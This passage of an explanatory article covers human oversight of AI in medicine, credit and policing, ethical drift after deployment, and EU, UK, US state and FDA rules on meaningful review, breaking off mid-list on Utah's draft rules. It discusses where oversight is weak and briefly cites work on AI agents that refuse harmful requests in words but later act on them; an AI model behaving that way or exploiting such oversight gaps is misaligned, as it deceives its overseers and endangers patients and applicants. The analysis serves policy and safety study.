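# Human review of high-stakes AI decisions, and how deployed systems drift from their ethical constraints

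## What human oversight and ethical drift mean

Human oversight of AI means giving people the job of watching an AI system and the power to correct or stop it. Laws and professional rules in medicine, transport and the courts rely on it as a safeguard against automated mistakes. Ethical drift is a gap that grows after launch between what a system does and the ethical constraints set when it was approved. An ethical constraint is a stated limit on the system's behavior, such as a requirement that error rates be equal across groups of patients or that no one be denied care without a doctor's judgment.

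### In, on and over the loop

A hospital might use AI to check head scans for bleeding. A patient comes into the emergency department after a fall and has a CT scan. The software marks suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and may move the scan up the queue. A radiologist looks at the images and the software's marks, writes or corrects the report, and signs it. Over the following months, a clinical safety officer checks how often the software raised an alarm across all the scans, how often radiologists disagreed with it, and whether anything changed after an update.

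Such tools are good, but they make mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports figures for three of them after more than 15 months of routine use in one city's radiology service. One processed 1,071 scans, of which 283 showed bleeding. It found 264 of those, missed 19, and raised 60 false alarms.

The radiologist who signs the report is *in the loop*, because a person must act before each AI output takes effect. If the software reorders the queue on its own, but a radiologist can see the order and change it, that radiologist is *on the loop*. The safety officer, who sets the system's limits and reviews its results in aggregate, is *over the loop*. The three roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing: the report stays unsigned in the first case, the queue still moves in the second, and the software keeps running until the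 next review in the third.

One piece of software can therefore have people in all three positions, so the claim that a system "has a human in the loop" means little unless we know which output the human controls. The reviewer is the person who checks outputs, and an override occurs when the reviewer replaces or rejects one.

Official documents use these labels inconsistently. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* describe in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command approaches. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online summary, defines "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which in many cases is "neither possible nor desirable". Because this definition requires a capability rather than a duty to act, a manager who could overrule a hiring recommendation but never opens one might still count. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains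 that "in command" covers the system's overall activity and the choice of when, if ever, to use it. That is close to "over the loop", which Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, used for a supervisory role in its 2020 framework.

The term "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it has several origins. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace it to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Someone who labels training images is in the loop in the machine learning sense, but does not protect any patient by doing so.

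### What overseers do

The loop terms specify where a person stands but not what the person is supposed to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, a colleague who happens to notice something odd doesn't count; somebody must hold the role and have the training for it. Under this definition, effectiveness also depends on results, meaning fewer and less severe harms, so a signature on every report is not evidence that oversight is effective.

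Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, and use head scans as one of their worked cases:

| Layer | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The scan at hand, and any disagreement between image and output | Override the output, look again, get a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alarm rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Retrain the software, narrow its use, suspend it |
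| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse events, use outside the approval | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

Oversight is layered because some faults do not show in a single case. A radiologist may find a bleed that the software missed in an elderly patient, but only a count over hundreds of scans can show that the software misses bleeds more often in the elderly than in the young. The systemic layer relies on such counts, so it is less reliable when radiologists do not record their overrides.

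Many hospitals do little to monitor AI tools after deployment. Radiology AI tools are "commonly unmonitored once deployed", according to Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes existing monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. A department may well have a radiologist but no safety officer to monitor the AI.

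Gaube and colleagues argue that to monitor, people need to have the relevant information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible at that moment. For example, a radiologist with a long queue may have the authority to intervene but not the time.

The same framework sets out three aims for the reviewer, each harder than the last. The first is *handover*, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, for example because the patient moved and blurred the images. The second is *error detection*, in which the reviewer spots a wrong output that looks like any other and decides whether to override it. This requires resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. The third is *synergy*, in which person and machine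 together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is hard to achieve because a reviewer can also introduce errors. The tool with 19 misses and 60 false alarms was wrong on 79 scans and right on 992. Suppose a reviewer corrects 50% of the wrong outputs (the catch rate). If the same reviewer also changes 4% of the right outputs to wrong ones (the wrongful override rate), the whole gain disappears. Even a reviewer who caught every error would only break even at a wrongful override rate of about 8%. This calculation treats a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad, which no clinician would, but it shows why wrongful overrides must be counted as well as catches.

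The human is not always the better reader, either. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* also shows bleeds that the software marked but radiologists left out of their reports. In one case, the software found only part of a small bleed and got its type wrong. A reviewer who rejected that output because of the wrong label would also have missed the bleed.

### An older problem: Bainbridge's irony

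The pairing of monitoring with intervention comes from supervisory control, the branch of engineering that studies processes a machine runs and a person supervises. Gaube and colleagues cite 1978 work by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. In 1983, a psychologist at University College London published a paper on what is wrong with this arrangement, and people who write about AI oversight still start from it.

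Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and takes away the practice that would let them do those tasks well. Her examples came mostly from process plants, with some from the flight deck. The operator's remaining jobs are to watch the automatic controls and to take over when they fail.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner, overshooting the target and correcting back. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which takes time to learn. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this, but someone who must step in suddenly has no such chance. Operators usually have to step in when something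 has gone wrong, which calls for more than average skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations would not be able to replace. This loss of unaided ability is now called deskilling.

Watching an automated plant is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone must notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that operators must judge whether the computer is deciding correctly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because the computer is there to decide better or faster than they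 can.

As remedies, she proposed a short spell of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and automatic systems that fail obviously. She thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

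How far does this carry over to the head scans? Only in part, I would say of the half-hour limit.

A radiologist with a full worklist stays busy, and about a quarter of the scans in the figures above showed bleeding. The software's errors are rarer. It called 747 scans clear and was wrong about 19 of them, or one in 39, so a radiologist who relies on the "clear" result is watching for an uncommon event, much like Bainbridge's operator. A radiologist who reads each image first stays in practice but saves less time. Mitchell and colleagues think the old problem has become worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer".

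### Ethical drift

Bainbridge's operators lose skill, but people can also lose ethical standards, and "ethical drift" referred to this human problem before it was applied to software. Carole Kleinman's 2006 article on nursing describes a "gradual erosion of ethical behavior" that happens without the person's awareness and is encouraged by workplace pressures. Its abstract appears in Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Ethical drift* (2025). The psychologist Robert Sternberg gave a similar account in Inside Higher Ed, writing that standards slip as people get used to their surroundings.

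Browne (2015), in *Nurses Narrative Examples of Moral and Ethical Drift*, applied Kleinman's terms to hospital software. She surveyed 297 critical-care nurses about their workarounds, and 45 of the accounts contained an ethical or moral dilemma. One nurse took the barcodes off insulin vials that would not scan and taped them to a badge. Another reported that nurses who had to verify a drug in pairs checked each other's badges instead, so that "the medication does not get double checked". Browne classified the second case as "moral drift", Kleinman's term for choosing a lesser evil and feeling justified by it. In both cases, the records stayed in order even though the human check had become a formality.

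Whether such erosion is unconscious is disputed. Yavari (2016), in *Does medical education erode medical trainees' ethical attitude and behavior?*, cites a survey of 1,853 medical students in Pennsylvania, 62% of whom believed that at least some of their ethical principles had weakened or gone, so these students had noticed the change. This question does not apply to software, where the analogy covers only the pattern of small departures from a standard that everyone still professes.

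AI researchers have not agreed on what ethical drift means. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the progressive change in a model's behaviour over a series of modified prompts, and measures the size of the change from one round to the next. This definition covers drift within a conversation, and would also count changes for the better. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" for agents that refuse a harmful request in words and later act on it. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses "agent drift" for behaviour that degrades over long use with no change to the model's parameters. The Ethics Centre's *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (2026) uses "value drift" for the change in the organisation itself. Someone responsible for a deployed system needs a fixed standard to measure drift against, and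 the limits set at approval provide one.

Suppose a hospital approves the head-scan software on condition that it miss bleeds no more often in patients over 80 than in younger ones, and tests at launch confirm this. If two years later the miss rate among the over-80s has doubled while the rate for everyone else has not changed, the system has undergone ethical drift. If the rates had been unequal from the first day and nobody had checked, the hospital would have a launch defect that it found late. Investigators would look for the cause of a defect in the original design and testing, and for the cause of drift in whatever has changed since launch. A hospital that never measured miss rates by age at launch cannot tell which problem it has.

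A deployed system can drift from its ethical constraints without any change to its software. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that when only the frequency of the outcome changes within groups, some fairness criteria still hold and others can fail. For example, a lender's model might approve 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, in each of two groups. If 80% of both groups would repay, the model approves 76% of each. If layoffs then hit one group and only 60% of its applicants would repay, the model approves 62% of that group and still 76% of the other. The system now violates a constraint of equal approval rates but still meets one of equal error rates, so whether it has drifted depends on which constraint was set when it was approved for use.

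Ethical drift also differs from a loss of accuracy. Software can get worse for everyone equally without breaching a fairness constraint, though it may well become unsafe. It can also keep its overall accuracy while errors move from one group to another, a change that a dashboard with a single accuracy figure would not show. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) therefore tracks accuracy and fairness separately. It examines models that predict surgical complications in US veterans' hospitals, checking every quarter for ten years for differences by race and sex. It calls a change in these differences "fairness drift".

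Anyone who runs or evaluates a system of this kind has to ask whether the human check works and whether the system stays within the limits of its approval. Each question needs its own evidence, since a diligent radiologist can keep correcting errors while the software gets steadily worse for one group, and a reviewer can approve everything a stable system produces. The questions overlap when the constraint itself requires a human decision. If a rule says that only a doctor may deny care, and the doctor starts approving denials without exercising judgment, the system has drifted even though its code hasn't changed.

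## What the law counts as real human involvement

A doctor can sign denials of care without reading the files, so a law that requires only a human decision is easy to satisfy without any real review. Legislators have tried two ways to require more, and EU law uses both. The AI Act imposes a duty of oversight, under which whoever builds or uses the system must arrange for competent people to watch it and intervene, whether or not anyone complains. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the person affected a right to object to having a machine alone decide on, for example, a loan or a benefit claim. A bank that scores loan applicants has to consider both.

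### The duty to provide oversight

The AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps judges research the law. Others are part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. The Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or police force, which uses it.

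Article 14 binds mainly the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood after amendments in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, through features in the software, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people who do the overseeing must be able to do five things:

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Radiologists using the head-scan software from the previous section would need to know, for example, whether it copes with blurred images.
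- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A radiologist has to know whether "80" means an 80% probability of bleeding or a point on the vendor's own scale.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
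- (e) Intervene in its operation or stop it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For software that reorders a queue of scans, a safe state might be a return to order of arrival.

The provider has to enable these five things only "as appropriate and proportionate". None of them requires a person to act before each output takes effect, so a system with a human on the loop can comply. The article also doesn't set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, or require anyone to measure that rate.

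The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. A large exception covers policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person rule does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Police who search recorded footage still face a weaker limit, as they may not base a decision that harms someone legally on the system's output alone.

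That limit comes from Article 26, which covers deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions and, so far as it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and representative. It has to keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and tell people when a stand-alone high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. For a radiologist with a long worklist, "support" matters most because it is the closest the Act comes to requiring that reviewers have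 enough time, but the article does not define the word.

None of these duties applies yet. The Act had set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. The dates are now as follows:

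| High-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone (hiring, credit, benefits, policing and others) | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market by then, for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Already on the market by then, for anyone else | Only after a significant change in design |

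The rule in the last row lets a company that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline keep selling it under the old terms as long as the design stays the same. This leaves a gap, because a system can drift from its ethical constraints without a design change. A private clinic could use such a tool for years without Article 14 or 26 applying to it, although medical device rules still would.

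### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

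Whether Article 22 applies depends on the word "solely". If one click by a bank employee were enough to make a decision partly human, the right would offer little protection. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

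The EU Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret. It argued that only the bank made decisions.

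The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no sure way to get an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

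After SCHUFA, having a human later in the process is not enough to keep a score from counting as an automated decision. It depends on how strongly that person relies on the score. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and the judgment concerned contracts, so it is uncertain whether it applies to other settings such as hospital triage. Companies that sell risk scores now have a legal reason to care how their customers use them, and customers whose staff almost never depart from the scores have a reason to find out why.

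### The UK: meaningful involvement, and what the official knew

The UK inherited Article 22, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts them among the most significant departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes this as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

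Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For other data, organisations are now largely free to automate significant decisions, provided they offer the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it, and obtain human intervention. Police forces work under similar rules, but can set the safeguards aside for reasons such as national security if someone reconsiders the decision, with meaningful involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. The official Northern Ireland business guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes this exemption.

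The statute gives one factor to consider in judging whether human involvement is meaningful, which is how far profiling produced the decision. Article 22D lets the government add more by regulation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for such regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026. Under its older guidance on AI, reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They have to weigh it, look at the other available information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The involvement also has to come while the decision is being made. A human appeal afterwards is one of the safeguards, but it does not turn an automated decision into a human one.

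Under these rules, a decision with only a weak human check counts as automated, so the safeguards apply. The weak check is not in itself unlawful, at least for data that are not sensitive. But an organisation that wrongly believes its reviewers are meaningfully involved will probably not have told people that the decision was automated or offered them a way to contest it. Those people will struggle to discover the mistake, because they cannot see whether the reviewer opened the file.

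Public bodies in the UK must also meet what lawyers call the Tameside duty of inquiry. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a school reorganisation that its newly elected leaders had dropped. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

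Applying the duty to an algorithmic decision means looking at the official who signed it. Suppose a benefits officer stops a payment because software has flagged the claim as likely fraud. A court can ask whether the officer knew what the flag was based on and how often it was wrong, and if not, whether it was reasonable to go ahead without finding out. It may not help that a data scientist in the same department knew the error rate, because the Court of Appeal held in 2005 that the law does not automatically treat ministers as knowing whatever their civil servants know.

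The duty binds public bodies but not banks or private employers, and judges let the decision-maker choose how much to inquire unless the choice was irrational. An officer who read a short, honest note on the software's error rates would probably meet the duty. Equality law can be more demanding. In a 2020 case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias, partly because the manufacturer treated its training data as confidential. The force pointed out that an officer checked each match before anyone acted on it. The judges accepted that this was a useful safeguard but not that it was enough, since humans also make mistakes in identifying people.

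### Colorado's attempt at a definition

The United States has no general federal equivalent of these laws. Colorado has gone furthest of any state in defining review. Its first AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law covers decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, healthcare and essential public services where an automated output "materially influences" the result.

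The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people who receive an adverse decision the right to request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence, and know enough about the system to understand its limitations and the main factors behind its output. The bill also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". This requirement goes beyond Article 14 of the AI Act because it covers what the reviewer does, as well as what the reviewer knows or is able to do. But the right exists only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and only for those who ask after the harm has occurred.

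California's rules, which start on the same day as Colorado's, apply only when a business decides without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out three conditions for involvement: the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer that meets these conditions is outside California's rules but may still fall under Colorado's statute, which also covers tools that only guide or assist a decision.

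Colorado's officials have struggled to draft detailed rules that let an outsider tell whether a reviewer defaults to the output. The Colorado Attorney General (2026) sensibly proposed in August that the reviewer should be independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, that managers should neither steer nor punish reviewers, and that no automated tool should assist in the review. But the same draft treats a full reversal as an indication that the review was meaningful, which is a poor measure because a reviewer who reversed correct decisions at random would score well on it.

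One of the draft's worked examples is also hard to reconcile with the statute, which directs reviewers to consider primary evidence. In the example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score fell below the threshold, without looking at the underlying evidence. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself would have been the decision.

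A revised draft of 6 October instead presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation", because the presumption also applies when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer.

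The objection is right about the evidence. The head-scan tool in the previous section was right about 93% of the time, so a flawless radiologist would agree with it that often, and one who never looked at an image would agree every time. On any single scan, the two would usually give the same answer. But the presumption is less harsh than this suggests, because a business can rebut it with evidence of independent review. If it fails to, the customer gets a notice and a chance to ask for a second look. The business holds the records of how its reviewers work, so it seems reasonable to make it produce them.

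The Attorney General must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Enforcement may come later because xAI is challenging the law in court. LawFuel reported in June that a stay bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion that xAI will file once the rules are final.

### Does a duty to be aware of automation bias reduce it?

Item (b) of Article 14 is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into a statute. The provider must enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they might be relying on the system too much, but the item does not require reviewers to rely on it less.

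Experiments give this approach limited support. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) had people monitor a simulated flight task with an automated aid, and trained some of them about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong prompt, but not errors of omission, in which they miss something because the aid failed to flag it. For the head-scan software, that would mean fewer accepted false alarms but just as many missed bleeds, which are more dangerous. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in experts or in novices.

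The same experiment is relevant to the two-person rule for biometric matches, since pairs did no better than people working alone. The Act requires two separate verifications, however, and the pairs did not verify separately. Much of the benefit of separate verification is probably lost if the second officer can see that the first has already confirmed the match.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make the main legal criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. People over-rely on a system largely because of its design and their working conditions, and requiring awareness of the bias changes neither. A radiologist who sees the software's marks before looking at the image is likely to be influenced by them, even after training about the bias. The provider decides when the marks appear and the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour, but item (b) applies only to the provider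 and requires no more than awareness.

Article 14 of the Act does address design. It requires systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". But it lacks detail, which EU product law normally leaves to harmonised standards. These are technical documents from the European standards bodies, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. A standard could require, for instance, that the software hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded a first reading. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves propose that the standards should draw on research into automation bias.

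The reply depends on standards that were not ready in time, which is one of the reasons the European Parliament and Council gave for postponing the high-risk rules. It also assumes that somebody can check the result. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares a checklist, which is cheap but may reveal little about whether oversight works, with an experiment on real reviewers, which is expensive and would have to be repeated in different workplaces. For item (b), a checklist would confirm that the manual contains a warning about automation bias. An experiment would mix outputs known to be wrong with real ones and count how many of the errors reviewers caught with and without the warning. Unless a standard requires something like the experiment, a provider may well be able to satisfy item (b) with a paragraph in the manual.

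## Where healthcare requires a clinician's decision

Some healthcare rules name the decisions that a clinician must make, and a few describe the required review in more detail than the AI Act does. European hospitals will have to assign competent overseers under that Act. In a survey cited in *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on medical AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of the software as medical devices, while the states regulate doctors, prescriptions and many insurers. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

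### Software that advises clinicians

A hospital may use software that reads a patient's record and suggests a diagnosis or a drug. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some of this software has not counted as a medical device, so its makers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. The agency explains where the line falls in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. To escape regulation, software must meet all four of these conditions:

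- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

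The head-scan software fails the first condition because it analyses images. It is a device however carefully radiologists check it.

Software that works from the written record must still meet the fourth condition, and the FDA recommends ways to do so. The developer should state which patients and clinicians the software is for and what data it needs. A plain-language description should explain how the developer built and tested the algorithm, on whose data and with what results. The output should also flag anything unusual about the patient's data, such as a missing value. A doctor choosing treatment for kidney failure could then see that the software had applied a guideline without a recent blood test, and order the test before deciding.

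A doctor who has no time to read this information cannot benefit from it, so the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition. It adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can stay unregulated, but software that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours is regulated as a device. Similarly, a tool that recommends a care pathway can stay unregulated if it is for chronic low back pain, but not if it is for acute back pain after an injury.

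In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That citation is thin, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review, described in the previous section, supports the concern better. It is also hard to see how a doctor could independently review a recommendation in less time than it takes to read the reasons for it.

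Software that fails the test is subject to FDA regulation, but failing does not ban it or require a doctor to make the decision. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Software that passes the test only has to make independent review possible. The FDA says that developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but it does not ask them to measure how many wrong recommendations doctors catch, so a vendor could meet the requirement with an excellent explanation that no doctor reads.

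Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to stay outside regulation. Since 2026, the FDA has tolerated a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. This may make passive acceptance easier, because a doctor who sees only one drug can click "accept" without having to choose among several.

### Prescribing

Existing law assumes that a licensed person writes a prescription. State and federal rules technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah grants the waiver through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a temporary contract not to enforce certain rules against one company as long as it follows agreed safeguards.

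The first such agreement for prescriptions went to Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne. In the one-year pilot, the AI may prescribe creams or gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid for mild cases, but not pills. It must turn away or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

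In Utah's pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, physician review decreases over time. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different account for pilots of this type. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company may apply to move to the next stage when the physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a fact, such as pregnancy, that requires sending the patient to a human. Physicians then review prescriptions retrospectively each week, and eventually audit a monthly sample of at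 least 10%. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review. The version that binds Nolla is the safety protocol attached to its contract with the office, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

On either account, the physician reviews each prescription at first and later only oversees the system. Each prescription still goes out under a physician's licence, though the physician may never have seen it. The consumer group Public Citizen criticises pilot designs of this kind because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

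Reviewing a sample of the AI's decisions can show how often it errs, but protects few of the patients affected by its errors. Suppose the AI sends 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A 10% sample will contain one of the wrong prescriptions on average, and in about one month out of three it will contain none.

The test for moving to lighter review has a weakness too, because a physician and an AI can agree and both be wrong. In another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health for psychiatric medication, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews before they reach the pharmacy. It then requires more than 99% over the next 1,000, which a physician reviews afterwards. If the AI got 3% of requests wrong, a physician who caught every error would disagree about 7 or 8 times in the first 250, and the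 company would probably fail. A physician who caught only half of the errors would disagree about 4 times, and the company would probably pass and move to lighter review. Having two physicians decide separately, before seeing the AI's answer, would be a better check.

The hard-stop requirement is stricter, but how strict it is in practice depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If one patient in 20 has one, 300 cases will include about 15. Even if the AI missed none of them, its true miss rate could be as high as about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

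The agreement for Doctronic's pilot originally allowed lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The pilot covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so those 250 would have averaged little more than one prescription per drug. Utah has since changed the threshold to 250 for each group of medications.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The policy office refused. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the office's finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", but licensed physicians were still overseeing it at the time. The finding therefore addresses the board's concern about present use better than its concern about what happens when physicians reduce their oversight. Tanner reports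 that a practitioner was still authorising every request in early November.

On 24 November 2026 the same office published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session, which it calls "not set in stone". The newsletter Nonalgorithmic describes the text in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes by what the system does before a clinician decides:

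| Class | What the system does | Where it may operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Anywhere |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only under a regulatory mitigation agreement |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a regulatory mitigation agreement |

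For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must assess "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, with the power to alter or refuse it. Five practices do not count:

- spot-checking some outputs and letting the rest through;
- looking at an output only once the patient has it;
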